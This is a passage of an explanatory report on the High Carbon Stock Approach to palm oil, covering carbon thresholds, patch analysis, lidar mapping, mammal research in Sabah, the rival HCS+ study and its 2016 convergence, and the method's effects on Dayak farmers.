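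The company has to stop clearing land before this process begins. Otherwise it could clear a patch of forest after the image is taken, and the surveyors would find open land there. Even with clearing stopped, an old image may not match the land, because other people may have cut the trees and scrub may have grown up since.

*The HCSA Toolkit* lists ten advice notes that the High Carbon Stock Approach issued to settle assessors' technical questions. Several deal with questions from this first phase, such as how many plots to use and where to put them, how to check the map on the ground, whether assessors may use a country's own land cover classes, and how old an image may be when fieldwork runs late. Another covers land under shifting cultivation, where a farmer's fallow can look the same as young regenerating forest.

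### What the carbon figure leaves out

The Steering Group described the method as "a pragmatic land use planning tool rather than a carbon assessment". The method leaves out roots, saplings and soil, which matters only if the omission affects forest and scrub unequally.

Leaving out roots probably makes little difference. Foresters commonly estimate root weight as a ratio of the weight above ground, as Winrock International explains. If that ratio is about the same in each class, adding roots would raise all the averages by a similar proportion and leave the classes in the same order. The threshold would be higher but would still separate the same two kinds of vegetation.

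Scrub consists largely of thin stems, so its carbon figure depends heavily on whether saplings are measured. In the 2012 report, Golden Agri-Resources and SMART conceded that young scrub might hold far more carbon than they had recorded, possibly more than the top of the range for its class, and recommended test plots to find out. Some of the gap between 27 and 60 tC/ha may therefore reflect which stems were measured. If so, the carbon figures would support the boundary between scrub and regrowing forest less strongly, though the two would still look different on the ground.

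Soil matters most where it is peat, which has its own rule. Assessors might class a peat swamp under low bushes as scrub in the first phase, but under the Steering Group's instructions it is then added to the protected area at the final planning stage. Under the 2017 manual, the assessment team uses a separate peat study and verifies it in the field.

### How accurate is the boundary?

Golden Agri-Resources and SMART reported that analysts could easily separate very different classes, such as medium density forest and open land. They found it harder to separate low density forest from old scrub, because there is no sharp boundary between them. Confusing these two classes does not change how much forest the map shows, since both count as forest. Mistaking young scrub for old scrub, or the reverse, would change the forest area, but the study gives no error rate for these mistakes.

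The discarded plots give some indication of the method's accuracy. In Kartika Prima Cipta, the team visited 101 plots in old and young scrub and discarded 43 before calculating the averages. In Buana Adhitama, the last concession, it visited 59 and discarded one. Across the whole study, the team usually discarded plots because it found farmland where it wanted natural vegetation. Practice may partly explain the improvement in Buana Adhitama, but the team had also redrawn its classes there after seeing the ground.

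Gardens remained hard to identify from images, which show tree cover but do not fully show how people use the land. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART warned that an area mapped as low density forest could be a timber plantation or a mixed garden.

Carbon measurements cannot settle every doubtful case either. Plot data of this kind usually have many low values and a few very high ones. If the 2011 data follow this pattern, their averages and spreads imply that about a quarter of old scrub plots held less than 35 tC/ha and about a quarter of young scrub plots held more. Even perfect satellite measurements of tree carbon would therefore often conflict with the vegetation map on individual plots.

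The 2012 report suggested that later studies try lidar, which measures canopy height with a laser. An aircraft or satellite sends down pulses of light, and the difference between their return times from the treetops and from the ground gives the height. Taller forest generally holds more carbon, and lidar can distinguish low scrub from young trees that look equally green in an ordinary image.

Lang, Schindler and Wegner (2021), in *High carbon stock mapping at large scale with optical satellite imagery and spaceborne LIDAR*, applied the idea to whole countries. They trained a neural network to predict canopy height from ordinary satellite images, using scattered height measurements from a lidar instrument on the International Space Station. They then used the network to estimate the height of every 10-metre pixel in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, with a typical error of 6.3 metres.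 From these heights, they could tell High Carbon Stock forest from degraded land with an overall accuracy of 86 percent.

An error of 6.3 metres is large for this purpose, because the FAO counts trees as forest from a height of 5 metres. The average also covers tall forest, so the error in low regrowth may be quite different. The 86 percent accuracy is also an average, combining easy cases, such as dense forest and bare ground, with the difficult ones at the boundary. If old and young scrub covered a fifth of a region and a map were 95 percent accurate everywhere else, an overall accuracy of 86 percent would mean that the map was right only half the time in the scrub.

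A map of this kind is useful for finding concessions that probably contain forest, or for checking a company's map for large omissions, but it can't replace a visit to the land. If 14 percent of a 15,000-hectare concession were misclassified, the error would cover 2,100 hectares, much of which could lie along the boundary that the company and its critics care about most. The High Carbon Stock Approach sets accuracy thresholds for assessors' maps, and the last of its ten advice notes deals with applying them where land cover is hard to classify.

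## Which patches of forest may still be cleared?

A company that follows the High Carbon Stock Approach may clear some forest that is correctly mapped as High Carbon Stock without breaking its "no deforestation" promise. Most of the forest it may clear stands in small patches far from any large block. Assessors identify these patches in the method's second phase, patch analysis.

In an introduction to the HCS Approach Steering Group's 2015 toolkit, the founders Poynton, Peter Heng of GAR and Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace asked whether to "sacrifice" smaller patches with less carbon and wildlife to conserve larger, well-connected ones. The method mostly allows this, because it aims to protect forest that can survive with a plantation around it. A two-hectare stand in the middle of an oil palm estate gets sun and wind from all sides, and people can reach every part of it in minutes. If a species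 dies out there, individuals from other forests may never cross the palms to recolonise it.

### Core area

The second version of the toolkit presents this reasoning as a decision tree, a flow chart that assessors use for each patch. *High Carbon Stock Approach and Analysis to Southeast Asia Regions* (Xu, 2019) reproduces the chart and applies its main steps to satellite data as a trial.

Assessors start by laying the forest map over maps of community land, High Conservation Value areas, peat and riverbanks. They then merge forest patches that touch. All four forest classes count alike at this point, so young regenerating forest and high density forest beside it become one patch.

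For each merged patch, assessors measure the core area, which excludes the outer 100 metres because conditions outside the forest affect that strip most. A patch with more than 100 hectares of core is high priority, one with 10 to 100 hectares is medium priority, and one with less than 10 is low priority.

Core area depends on a patch's shape as well as its size. A square patch with sides of *s* metres loses 100 metres on every side, so its core covers (*s* − 200)² square metres. A long, thin patch of the same total area has a much smaller core.

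| Patch | Total area (ha) | Core area (ha) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 500 m on a side | 25 | 9 | Low |
| Two such squares joined, 1,000 m by 500 m | 50 | 24 | Medium |
| Square, 1,200 m on a side | 144 | 100 | On the line between medium and high |
| Rectangle, 5,200 m by 400 m | 208 | 100 | On the line between medium and high |
| Strip 200 m wide and 20 km long | 400 | 0 | Low |

No patch smaller than about 139 hectares can be high priority, because even a circle, the most compact shape, needs that much forest to have 100 hectares of core. A strip 200 metres wide along a river has no core, however long it is.

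A small gap can therefore change a patch's priority. If someone clears a strip 20 metres wide through the middle of the 144-hectare square, only 2.4 hectares of forest disappear, but the two remaining patches have just 39 hectares of core each, which makes both medium priority. This is another reason to stop all clearing before an assessment begins. A mapping error of a few pixels can also affect a much larger area, since misreading a line of scrub can split a large patch in two or join two small ones.

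### From patch to decision

The company must keep every high priority patch. It must also keep any smaller patch that is within 200 metres of a high priority patch or links two of them, because animals can use it to move between larger areas of forest. The remaining patches are small or medium-sized and isolated.

For an isolated medium priority patch, assessors judge the risk that people will damage or clear it. They look for public roads, settlements, navigable waterways, mines, logging and plantations nearby. If the risk is low, the company keeps the patch. It also keeps a high-risk patch that has more than 10 hectares of low, medium or high density forest, but must take measures against the threat. A high-risk patch with 10 hectares or less of such forest goes on to a wildlife check.

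The decision on an isolated, low-priority patch depends on how much natural forest remains in the surrounding landscape. If forest covers 30 to 80 percent of the landscape, the company may provisionally plant the patch or use it in a trade. If forest covers less than 30 percent, assessors first check the patch for wildlife, presumably because a small remnant matters more where little other forest remains. Landscapes with more than 80 percent forest raise separate problems.

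The wildlife check begins with a desk exercise that considers features such as streams and steep slopes. If this is inconclusive, assessors carry out a rapid biodiversity assessment in the field. An Indonesian-language training document by Tools for Transformation (2017) describes it as a quick appraisal of the potential biodiversity in low and medium priority patches, and shows vegetation plots from 2 to 20 metres on a side. Assessors can skip this survey if the High Conservation Value assessment has already covered the patches. The company keeps any patch found to be significant for biodiversity and may clear the rest.

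The table applies these rules to four imaginary patches, all of them square.

| Patch | Core area (ha) | Landscape 45% forest | Landscape 25% forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 300 ha | 235 | Keep | Keep |
| B: 25 ha of young regenerating forest, 150 m from A | 9 | Keep | Keep |
| C: 64 ha beside a village, 2 km from A, with 8 ha of low density forest and the rest young regenerating | 36 | Check wildlife | Check wildlife |
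| D: 25 ha of high density forest, 2 km from A | 9 | May clear or trade | Check wildlife |

Patch D has the densest forest of the three smaller patches, but it is the only one that the company may clear without a wildlife check. Patch B is safe because it is 150 metres from A. If it were 210 metres away, it would get the same treatment as D. Forest density affects the decision only for isolated medium priority patches at high risk.

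The risk test can also be very strict. Xu applied a version of the decision tree to land around Bangkok, counting anything within one or two kilometres of roads, farmland, palm oil mills or settlements as risky. No isolated medium priority patch qualified as low risk. This was a student exercise, and its carbon data had pixels 500 metres wide, far too coarse for a real assessment. But plantation districts also have many roads and villages, so many patches there will probably fail the same test.

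These results are still provisional. Assessors next add the land that other rules protect, including peat, riverbanks and the first four categories of High Conservation Value, so the riverside strip with no core may still be protected. They also look, over a distance of at least 5 kilometres, for low and medium priority patches that could serve as corridors or stepping stones to high priority forest elsewhere. Patch D could be saved at this stage if it stood between two larger forests.

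### Give and take

By now the map usually has narrow fingers of forest sticking out into land that the company may plant, and pockets of scrub cutting into the forest. Under a rule called "give and take", the company may clear the fingers, along with some low and medium priority patches, if it fills in the pockets and restores forest in the conservation area. It must give more land to conservation than it takes for planting.

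Suppose a concession has the 144-hectare square from the first table and two isolated squares of 25 hectares each. The company clears the two small squares and in return restores 60 hectares of scrub, in a strip 500 metres wide along one side of the large block. The block now measures 1,700 by 1,200 metres and has 150 hectares of core. The three original patches had a total of 118 hectares of core, so the core area increases by 27 percent, and the total area of forest increases by 10 hectares.

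However, the gains come later than the losses. If the small squares were low density forest with the average carbon from the Kalimantan inventory, they would hold about 5,350 tonnes. Sixty hectares of average scrub would hold about 1,620 tonnes. To make up the loss, the restored strip would have to gain another 5,350 tonnes, bringing it to about 116 tC/ha, which is more than the average for low density forest. People would also have to leave it alone while it grew. As worded, the rule compares only areas, so a hectare of scrub awaiting restoration counts for as much as a hectare of standing forest.

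Assessors finish by checking the proposed boundaries on the ground. The result is an Integrated Conservation and Land Use Plan, which divides the concession into conservation areas, land for planting and land for community use. According to the High Carbon Stock Approach, the affected communities must agree to the plan before the company starts work. The *Guidance for using the HCV-HCSA assessment report template* asks assessors to describe their patch analysis and comment on its outcome, so a reviewer can question their judgement.

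The High Carbon Stock Approach's *Putting No Deforestation into Practice* (2019) reports that almost 3 million hectares had been registered for assessment by March 2019. Assessors had identified more than 575,000 hectares of High Carbon Stock forest for conservation, about 19 percent of the registered land.

### Do the cut-offs match what animals need?

The method uses carbon and patch size instead of full wildlife surveys, so its value for conservation depends on whether large, carbon-rich patches have more wildlife. Nicolas Deere, an ecologist at the University of Kent, and his colleagues tested this in Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo.

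Deere, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2017), in *High carbon stock forests provide co-benefits for tropical biodiversity*, modelled how likely each mammal species is to occupy a place and found that forest with more carbon supported more mammals. Threatened species such as orangutans and clouded leopards accounted for much of this relationship, according to the University of Kent's *Protecting 'high carbon' rainforests also protects threatened wildlife*, though the strength of the relationship varied with the species and the source of the carbon data. In Mongabay's *More big mammals found in high carbon forests, says new study* (2017), Deere called the work the first validation of the High Carbon Stock Approach. He also warned that researchers still had to find out how splitting forest into smaller pieces affects wildlife.

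Deere, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues examined that question in *Implications of zero-deforestation commitments* (2020). They set automatic cameras at 128 locations, 60 in continuous forest and 68 in fragments of 1 to 590 hectares among the oil palms. The cameras ran for 10,097 nights between June 2015 and December 2017. The researchers studied 38 mammal species weighing more than a kilogram, and ranked the fragments by core area, as the toolkit prescribes. They identified the fragments on a carbon map made with lidar, counting land with more than 35 tC/ha as forest. Assessors would have used vegetation classes instead, so they might have drawn some patches differently.

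Threatened species were 37 percent more abundant in high priority patches than in medium priority ones, and 45 percent more abundant than in low priority ones. For species heavier than 25 kilograms, the differences were 40 and 47 percent. Medium and low priority patches had similar numbers of mammals. The study therefore supports treating the largest patches differently, but gives little support for a dividing line at 10 hectares of core.

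The team also estimated how many species a patch of a given size would support. Their model gives the expected abundance, λ, of each species at a location. The chance that at least one animal of that species uses the location is 1 − e^(−λ), which is 39 percent when λ is 0.5 and 86 percent when λ is 2. Adding these chances for all 38 species gives the expected number of species. The estimates below are for patches of average forest quality.

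| Core area (ha) | Expected species, out of 38 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.7 | 10.7–14.9 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 11.2–15.9 |
| 500 | 16.6 | 13.3–20.2 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 15.9–25.7 |
| 1,500 | 24.5 | 18.6–31.1 |
| 2,000 | 28.5 | 21.2–36.6 |
| 3,200 | 38.0 | 27.5–49.6 |

A patch that just reaches high priority would support about 35 percent of the species, and going from 10 to 100 hectares of core adds less than one. This small gain is hard to reconcile with the much greater abundance of threatened species in high priority patches. Part of the explanation may be that the larger patches in the high priority group, which ranged up to 590 hectares, raised its average.

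The figures for very large patches are much less reliable. No fragment in the study was larger than 590 hectares, so the last four rows are extrapolations. The estimates rise almost in a straight line, by about eight species for every 1,000 hectares, whereas ecologists usually find that such curves flatten as the area grows. The last interval extends to 49.6 species, although the study covered only 38. The 3,200-hectare figure is best read as a rough indication that an intact set of mammals needs thousands of hectares. The finding that 100 hectares is far too little is based on patches the team actually sampled, but earlier research reported that fragments in oil palm could retain 70 percent of species.

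### Hunting and forest quality

Factors other than patch size also affect mammals. Deere and colleagues estimated hunting pressure from the number of people living nearby and how easily they could reach the forest. They also measured forest quality, including the proportion of dense forest in each patch.

| Conditions | Core area needed for all 38 species (ha) |
|---|---|
| No hunting, better forest | 2,108 |
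| No hunting, average forest | 3,199 |
| Hunting, better forest | 4,531 |
| Hunting, average forest | 27,498 |

The last figure is larger than any of the four concessions in GAR's Kalimantan inventory, each of which covered 14,000 to 20,000 hectares. If it were right, a company could leave its whole concession as forest and still lose species to hunters.

It is also the least well supported of the four figures, because it is nearly fifty times the size of the largest fragment in the study. The evidence that hunting affected the mammal community as a whole was modest. Adding hunting to a model did not improve its score on the team's measure of how well it predicts new data, whether or not the model already included forest quality. However, hoofed animals declined steeply where hunting pressure was high, and they make up more than 70 percent of the hunted species that people eat in Sabah.

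Large patches were not clearly safer from hunters than small ones. Average hunting pressure was almost the same in low and medium priority patches and only slightly lower in high priority ones, probably because plantation roads make nearly all the forest easy to reach. Protecting the mapped patches therefore also requires measures against hunting. The toolkit requires measures against threats in some risky patches, but it ranks patches by priority before anyone has considered hunting.

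### The case for keeping small patches

Few patches are large enough to be high priority, and in the Sabah landscape 91 percent were low or medium priority. Deere and colleagues cite an average patch size of 120 hectares in sustainably managed plantations, and even a circular patch of that size would have only 84 hectares of core. They argue that companies should manage patches together, considering how much forest there is in total and how it is arranged across the landscape. On this view, small fragments and riverside strips deserve protection whatever their priority, because they connect larger forests.

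The Sabah results partly support this argument. Mammals were less abundant in fragments farther from continuous forest, so stepping stones could well help them. But the team measured distance to forests of more than 10,000 hectares, not to the much smaller blocks that count as high priority. The study therefore did not test the toolkit's 200-metre limit.

Small patches may also matter more for plants, frogs and insects, which can sometimes persist in a few hectares where a large mammal could not. A study of mammals heavier than a kilogram would not detect this. Farmers tend to clear flat, fertile land first, so a small fragment there may be the last example of its type of forest. The High Conservation Value assessment should identify such a fragment if the ecosystem is rare enough, but not every useful remnant will qualify.

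Another problem is that the losses add up. In a landscape of 50,000 hectares that is 31 percent forest, a company may provisionally clear isolated low priority patches without a wildlife check. Once it has cleared 21 squares of 25 hectares, forest cover drops below 30 percent. If assessors then use the new figure for the next concession, they have to check similar patches for wildlife before anyone clears them, and the first company would have faced an easier test only because it arrived earlier.

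Defenders of the trade can also cite the Sabah study. Deere and colleagues found fewer mammals in low and medium priority patches, and so concluded that directing clearance towards small fragments could limit the harm, provided that companies conserved the larger ones. If ten small patches each have the same 13 or so hardy species, keeping all ten protects little more than keeping one. Some growers who wanted changes to the method accepted that small remnants needed separate treatment. In Eco-Business' *When is tree-cutting deforestation?*, Simon Lord of the palm oil company Sime Darby called for the method to converge with a rival one, and noted that both included a patch analysis of small blocks of about 10 hectares.

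A single trade does little for mammals, however. In the earlier example, the company cleared two small squares and enlarged the core of the main block from 100 to 150 hectares. At the rate that Deere and colleagues estimated, this would add about 0.4 of a mammal species, and only after the scrub had grown into forest. To keep most of the mammals, companies would have to make many such trades around the same block until it covered thousands of hectares. A block that large could easily cross concession boundaries, so neighbouring companies would have to plan it together.

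## Why did other companies want a different threshold?

When GAR adopted its provisional threshold in February 2011, it asked the other main palm oil companies to take up the issue. In January 2014 several of the largest signed the *Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto*, promising not to develop high carbon stock forest "once HCS has been defined". GAR, Greenpeace and The Forest Trust had published a definition in 2012, but the signatories did not adopt it and instead agreed to pay for research that would produce another.

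The growers who signed were Sime Darby, IOI, Kuala Lumpur Kepong (KLK), Asian Agri and Musim Mas. Together they produced nearly a tenth of the world's palm oil, according to Mongabay's *Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto group's High Carbon Stock forests study* (2015). The agricultural trader Cargill signed too.

Calen May-Tobin of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US campaign group, said in Eco-Business' *Row erupts over magic number that could save forests from palm oil* that companies worried about the 35-tonne threshold "because it doesn't allow them to clear land". The Manifesto's signatories replied that no accepted method weighed forest against economic development. In an annex to the Manifesto, they told the researchers to correct this. The new definition had to be acceptable to the industry and not hamper the development of "fragile economies", but it could differ from region to region.

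### Two groups and one term

The signatories and the campaigners soon disagreed about what should happen while the scientists worked. WWF, Greenpeace and the Forest Peoples Programme, which defends the land rights of forest communities, asked the growers to plant only on grassland and scrub until the study was complete. The companies called the request "unacceptable" because it left governments and rural communities out of decisions about their own development. The study's co-chair, the British environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, recalls in *New Commitments from Palm Oil Companies* that the companies also thought following the RSPO's procedures for new plantings was reassurance enough. But those procedures did not cover the land in dispute, because the RSPO allowed members to clear any forest that was neither primary nor of High Conservation Value (Burton et al., 2016).

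All three campaign groups turned down places on the study's steering committee. Later in 2014 the growers announced a temporary halt to clearing "potential" HCS areas. In their *Joint NGO media briefer on High Carbon Stock (HCS) Approach* (2014), WWF, Greenpeace, the Forest Peoples Programme and Rainforest Action Network called this a good first step, but said it was unclear what the companies meant by "potential". As with the pledge, outsiders could therefore check the halt only with a working definition of forest, and the growers disputed the one already in use.

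Meanwhile, the method's supporters had met in Singapore on 25 and 26 August 2014 to set up a body to govern it. The HCS Approach Steering Group's *Steering Group established to oversee the High Carbon Stock (HCS) Approach* lists seven companies that took part: GAR, Asia Pulp and Paper, Wilmar, Cargill, Golden Veroleum Liberia, Agropalma and New Britain Palm Oil. All seven agreed to stop clearing land for plantations until they had completed assessments and put plans in place to protect the forest. The first Steering Group had eight members: GAR, Asia Pulp and Paper, Wilmar, Agropalma, Greenpeace, WWF, the Forest Peoples Programme and The Forest Trust.

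Some companies belonged to both camps. Cargill had signed the Manifesto and joined the Singapore meeting. Wilmar sat on the Steering Group while helping to fund the rival study, and Musim Mas later joined the Steering Group as well. Consumer brands were writing "HCS" into their buying policies. In an article for Eco-Business, the four campaign groups asked whether everyone was talking about the same HCS. Companies were using the term differently, so a buyer could not tell from a supplier's policy which forest the supplier meant to keep.

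### What the HCS+ study proposed

Porritt shared the chair with John Raison, a scientist from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, who led the study. The five growers funded it along with Cargill, Unilever, Wilmar and IDH, a Dutch trade body, according to MPOC's *Uncertainty prevails on what really constitutes high carbon stocks*. Porritt disclosed in *Sustainable Palm Oil* that his organisation, Forum for the Future, had partnerships with Sime Darby and Unilever. More than 50 scientists contributed to the study, which produced a method called HCS+. The final report came out in London on 15 December 2015, supported by 17 research papers.

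HCS+ set a limit of 75 tC/ha. *Presentation to the RSPO Round Table* (Raison, 2015) confirms that this meant above-ground carbon, which the older method also measured. Companies could not clear any forest above the limit, but they could clear some forest below it if the development as a whole was carbon neutral.

The limit was different in the draft from June 2015. Khor Reports' *HCS+ Science Study proposes strong carbon threshold?* reproduces parts of that draft, in which the 75 tonnes of carbon per hectare included roots and dead wood. The draft allowed 100 tonnes of dry plant matter above ground and added 25 tonnes each for roots and dead wood. Half of the resulting 150 tonnes is carbon, so the draft limit above ground was only 50 tC/ha. It was meant to protect secondary forest once it had been growing for about 20 years.

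Forest that reaches 50 tC/ha in 20 years gains 2.5 tC/ha a year and at that rate reaches 75 tC/ha after 30 years, which matches the figure for 30-year-old secondary forest in Raison's table. The change between the draft and the final version therefore meant that regrowing forest had to be about ten years older to be protected.

The scientists evidently did not begin with the figure their sponsors wanted. Khor Reports (2013) had heard, well before the study began, that some big companies were ready to settle on 75 tonnes or more, but that was hearsay, and growers intensely disliked the draft. One told Khor Reports that it might be the "death-knell" for any legitimate expansion of the industry. Others had expected a looser limit for West Africa and found the same one everywhere. The later increase does look like a response to such complaints.

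The study set a separate limit for soil, under which a plantation could cause a loss of no more than 75 tC/ha over a 25-year planting cycle, the same loss that the draft allowed for vegetation. Drained tropical peat loses far more, about 17 tC/ha a year, or 425 over the cycle. The draft also calculated that a centimetre of typical peat holds about 6 tonnes of carbon per hectare, so a layer 12.5 centimetres deep holds 75 tonnes. The final rule excluded all peat and any other organic layer more than 15 centimetres deep. This was strict by the industry's standards, since an RSPO manual counted soil as peat only from a depth of 50 centimetres.

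The study made an exception for patches of peat under 20 hectares that had already been cleared and drained. Companies could plant these, on the grounds that planting could reduce emissions from rot and repeated fires. May-Tobin objected that plantations on peat emit 18 to 22 tonnes a year, or 450 to 550 over 25 years. His figures show that such a plantation could not be carbon neutral by itself, but not whether it would emit less than the same patch left drained and burning.

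Carbon neutrality applied to the concession as a whole. A company would add up the carbon it lost by clearing forest, then subtract what its palms gained on poorer land and what its protected forest gained by growing. The protected forest could be in another of the company's concessions in the same natural region. Its growth counted only if it resulted from active management and was verified. A company that fell short would face penalties.

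Finally, HCS+ required a plantation to leave local people better off. Before any clearing, auditors would check that local people had consented and had land for their livelihoods. A proposed Palm Oil Welfare Index would record incomes, food security, clean water and public facilities before development and track them afterwards. The draft had linked these benefits to carbon, so that a company could clear forest of 35 or 40 to 50 tC/ha if it brought "major" local benefits, a term that growers found hard to interpret. By November 2015 Raison was presenting the environmental, social and economic tests as independent, so that doing well on one could not make up for failing another. The social requirements addressed a weakness in the older method. In *Getting Real about Palm Oil*, Porritt writes that the original study had almost entirely overlooked the rights and interests of local people.

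### One concession under both rules

Suppose a concession covers 10,000 hectares of mineral soil, and each vegetation class holds the average carbon recorded for it in GAR's Kalimantan inventory. Raison gives oil palm an average of 30 tC/ha. The last column shows the carbon gained or lost if the company plants oil palm on all the land in a class.

| Class | Area (ha) | Carbon (tC/ha) | HCS Approach | HCS+ | Change if planted (tC) |
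|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density forest or denser | 3,000 | 107 or more | Keep | Keep | – |
| Young regenerating forest | 2,000 | 60 | Keep | May clear | −60,000 |
| Scrub | 2,500 | 27 | May plant | May plant | +7,500 |
| Open land | 2,500 | 17 | May plant | May plant | +32,500 |

Raising the threshold from 35 to 75 tC/ha changes the status of only one class, young regenerating forest, and increases the land open to planting from 5,000 to 7,000 hectares. In practice the difference would be smaller, because the older method's patch analysis also opens some small, isolated stands of young forest to planting, and both methods exclude land of High Conservation Value and land that communities refuse to give up.

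The carbon-neutral rule does little to stop the company from clearing all 2,000 hectares. Clearing them loses 60,000 tonnes of carbon, and the palms planted on scrub and open land gain 40,000, leaving a shortfall of 20,000. If protected forest gains 2.5 tonnes per hectare a year, each hectare gains 62.5 tonnes over the 25-year planting cycle, so 320 hectares would cover the shortfall. If half of that growth would have happened anyway, the company would need 640 hectares, but it is already keeping 3,000.

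The balance also leaves out the young forest's future growth, because Raison's version sets the company's gains against only the carbon standing on the day of clearing. If the 2,000 hectares were left alone and kept growing at the same rate, they would add 125,000 tonnes over 25 years and end up with more carbon than the average low density forest. GAR had used this same future growth to justify its low threshold.

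Greenpeace's *Plantation industry and NGOs agreed a way to end deforestation* claimed that the draft would also open low and medium density forest to clearing. That is wrong on the Kalimantan averages, since both classes hold well over 75 tC/ha. But HCS+ would have mapped carbon directly, using lidar from aircraft, instead of sorting vegetation into classes. The spread of GAR's measurements suggests that about three in ten of its low density plots held less than 75 tC/ha, and that about a quarter of the young regenerating plots held more. A carbon map would therefore have allowed some older, damaged forest to be cleared and protected some young forest.

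Nobody seems to have published a count of the hectares on a real concession that the two methods would classify differently. The only field test of HCS+ was on three very different estates in Gabon run by the agribusiness Olam. High Carbon Stock Science Study's *Gabon Case Study* (2016) describes near-continuous HCS forest over much of one estate and hardly any on another, which was three-quarters savannah. By the time the final study came out, the parties had argued over the threshold for two years without measuring how it would change the map of what could be cleared, and Simon Lord of Sime Darby was still asking in Eco-Business whether the methods really differed that much.

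### Counting tonnes or keeping forest

The companies' best argument was that a rule about carbon should be based on carbon emissions. Porritt, in *Latest Chapter in the Palm Oil and Deforestation Saga*, said that HCS+ aimed for net zero emissions rather than zero deforestation, because every tonne of carbon dioxide matters to the climate but not every hectare of forest does. Much of the support for the 35-tonne figure came from carbon-debt calculations, which helps his case.

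That reasoning doesn't lead to a threshold of 75 tC/ha, however. Raison's own average for oil palms is 30 tC/ha, so clearing anything denser causes a carbon loss that has to be offset on other land. The 75-tonne limit was a judgement about how old a forest should be before it gets full protection, much like the founders' judgement about old scrub. A scientific review from the same year, *Change in carbon stocks arising from land-use conversion to oil palm plantations* (2015), advised against using carbon as the only criterion for deciding which land to convert.

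Porritt's argument about enforcement is harder to dismiss. He thought a ban on clearing forest was in effect a ban on new plantations, and that illegal encroachment would keep degrading the forest it spared. Lord added that a company under HCS+ would need its protected forest to grow, because its carbon accounts depended on that growth. He had often seen companies remove High Conservation Value areas from their concessions for convenience. He also warned that governments of heavily forested regions might abandon the older method and cite their right to develop.

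Charlotte Opal of The Forest Trust doubted that the offsets would work. She said companies already had legal trouble setting aside forest inside their own concessions, and questioned how they would protect forest they did not control. They would also have to prove that the forest would have grown less without them. The older method has the same legal problem, as GAR knew from its dealings with the Indonesian government. But when protection fails under the older method, only the protected patch is lost, while under HCS+ the company has also cleared another forest in exchange for protecting it.

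The campaigners mainly argued that carbon had only ever been a sign of a forest's condition. *What's new with the HCS Approach* (Rosoman 2015) gave the method's key question as "Which areas are forest?" HCS+ did not answer that question, because it deliberately left forest undefined. Greenpeace complained that it treated forests like "mere sticks of carbon". This objection seems decisive here, because brands had promised their customers no deforestation, and a supplier that clears 20-year-old forest breaks that promise however well it balances its carbon.

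Campaigners also objected to how long the study took. The Manifesto had allowed six months for the research in Southeast Asia and twelve in Africa, but the final report appeared 23 months after the signing. Mighty Earth, a US campaign group, later said that some companies had used the debate as an excuse to delay protecting forest. The signatories did announce a halt to clearing in 2014, after first refusing one, but no outsider could verify it.

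### The agreement of November 2016

Talks on a single method began in October 2015, two months before the final HCS+ report. A month into the talks, Rosoman listed both sides' shared aims, which were to protect primary and older secondary forest, analyse small patches, take account of soil carbon, use lidar and obtain communities' consent. The two sides still disagreed about young regenerating forest and carbon neutrality.

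Law Insider's *HCS Convergence Agreement* opens by limiting its scope to oil palm in moist tropical forest that farming and logging have already broken up. The negotiators announced the agreement in Bangkok on 8 November 2016. The HCS Convergence Working Group's *HCS Convergence Process Concludes* (2016) names fifteen organisations that agreed to it, including GAR, Cargill, Wilmar, Unilever, Greenpeace, WWF and all five growers from the Manifesto.

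The growers gave up most on young regenerating forest. It stayed in the protected category, and a company could no longer hope to clear that whole category by showing that it held less than 75 tC/ha. It is less clear how much the campaigners conceded. The agreement covers how to decide about young forest in fragmented landscapes, and version 2.0 of the toolkit allows some patches of it to be cleared. But Greenpeace had acknowledged in 2015 that the method already allowed the clearing of small, isolated patches. Rosoman's slides from that year also include the step in which assessors look for denser forest in a patch at risk.

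The growers also gave up the carbon-neutral test, though the RSPO later returned to a carbon balance. In exchange, the Steering Group accepted a larger role for carbon measurements and lidar. The vegetation class and the patch analysis now determine what a company may clear, much as the founders had wanted since 2013, and neither 35 nor 75 tonnes is decisive on its own. The growers who had objected to a fixed threshold of 35 tonnes got it removed, but they did not gain the extra land that a higher threshold would have let them clear.

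According to Eco-Business' *Industry, NGOs agree to single approach to eliminating deforestation*, peatland remained protected and the new method also dealt with carbon below ground. Greenpeace had praised the HCS+ scientists' soil research while attacking their conclusions. The campaigners also accepted that the older method needed much fuller social rules. Marcus Colchester of the Forest Peoples Programme had warned in 2014 that environmental goals could leave people with even less land. He now welcomed requirements on customary rights, food security and community involvement in planning, but wanted independent verification and a means of redress to follow.

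Control of the method went to the Steering Group. HCS+ ended as a separate scheme, and its backers, who had declined to follow the Steering Group two years earlier, agreed to work on the remaining issues as participants in it. Both sides also intended to merge the work with that of the HCV Resource Network.

The drafting was well advanced by the time of the announcement. RSPO (2016) had invited comments on selected new chapters between 30 September and 30 October, after the two sides settled the key elements. Version 2.0 came out in May 2017, and the social requirements are the second of its seven modules in the HCS Approach's *Resources*. In Eco-Business' *Industry-NGO coalition releases toolkit for making 'No Deforestation' commitments a reality*, Rosoman said the social requirements were still a draft and needed field testing. He said work also remained on adapting the method for small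 farmers, bringing its forest carbon estimates into national carbon accounts, and working out how to apply "no deforestation" in regions that are still mostly forest.

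## What did the method mean for villagers and small farmers?

Many Dayak families in Borneo live partly by shifting cultivation. They clear a plot, farm it briefly, then leave it fallow for some years until the soil recovers and they clear it again. At any time, a family is farming only a small part of the land it uses, and much of the rest is regrowth of different ages.

A satellite image shows the regrowth but not the family's claim to it. Cheyns and colleagues quote a villager who said that fields left for six to ten years "may now look like forest". Old rubber gardens can also be mistaken for forest, because the trees' crowns close over and other plants grow between the trunks. So can *tembawang*, the mixed gardens of the Dayak. According to Mongabay's *New farmers foundation supports deforestation-free products in Indonesia* (2023), farmers make them by planting durian, spices and other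 tree crops before leaving a plot to regrow.

Fallow land also has an owner. *Independent Review of the Social Impacts of Golden Agri Resources' Forest Conservation* (Colchester, Jiwan and Kleden, 2014) describes land ownership among the Dayak Mayan of West Kalimantan. The family that first clears a plot keeps it while it lies fallow, as long as the family continues to assert its claim. The village owns uncleared forest, sacred sites and old settlement sites in common.

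### A rotation on a carbon map

A family might have twenty one-hectare plots and clear the oldest one every year. If regrowth adds 2.5 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year, the rate implied by the HCS+ draft, the land would look like this just after clearing.

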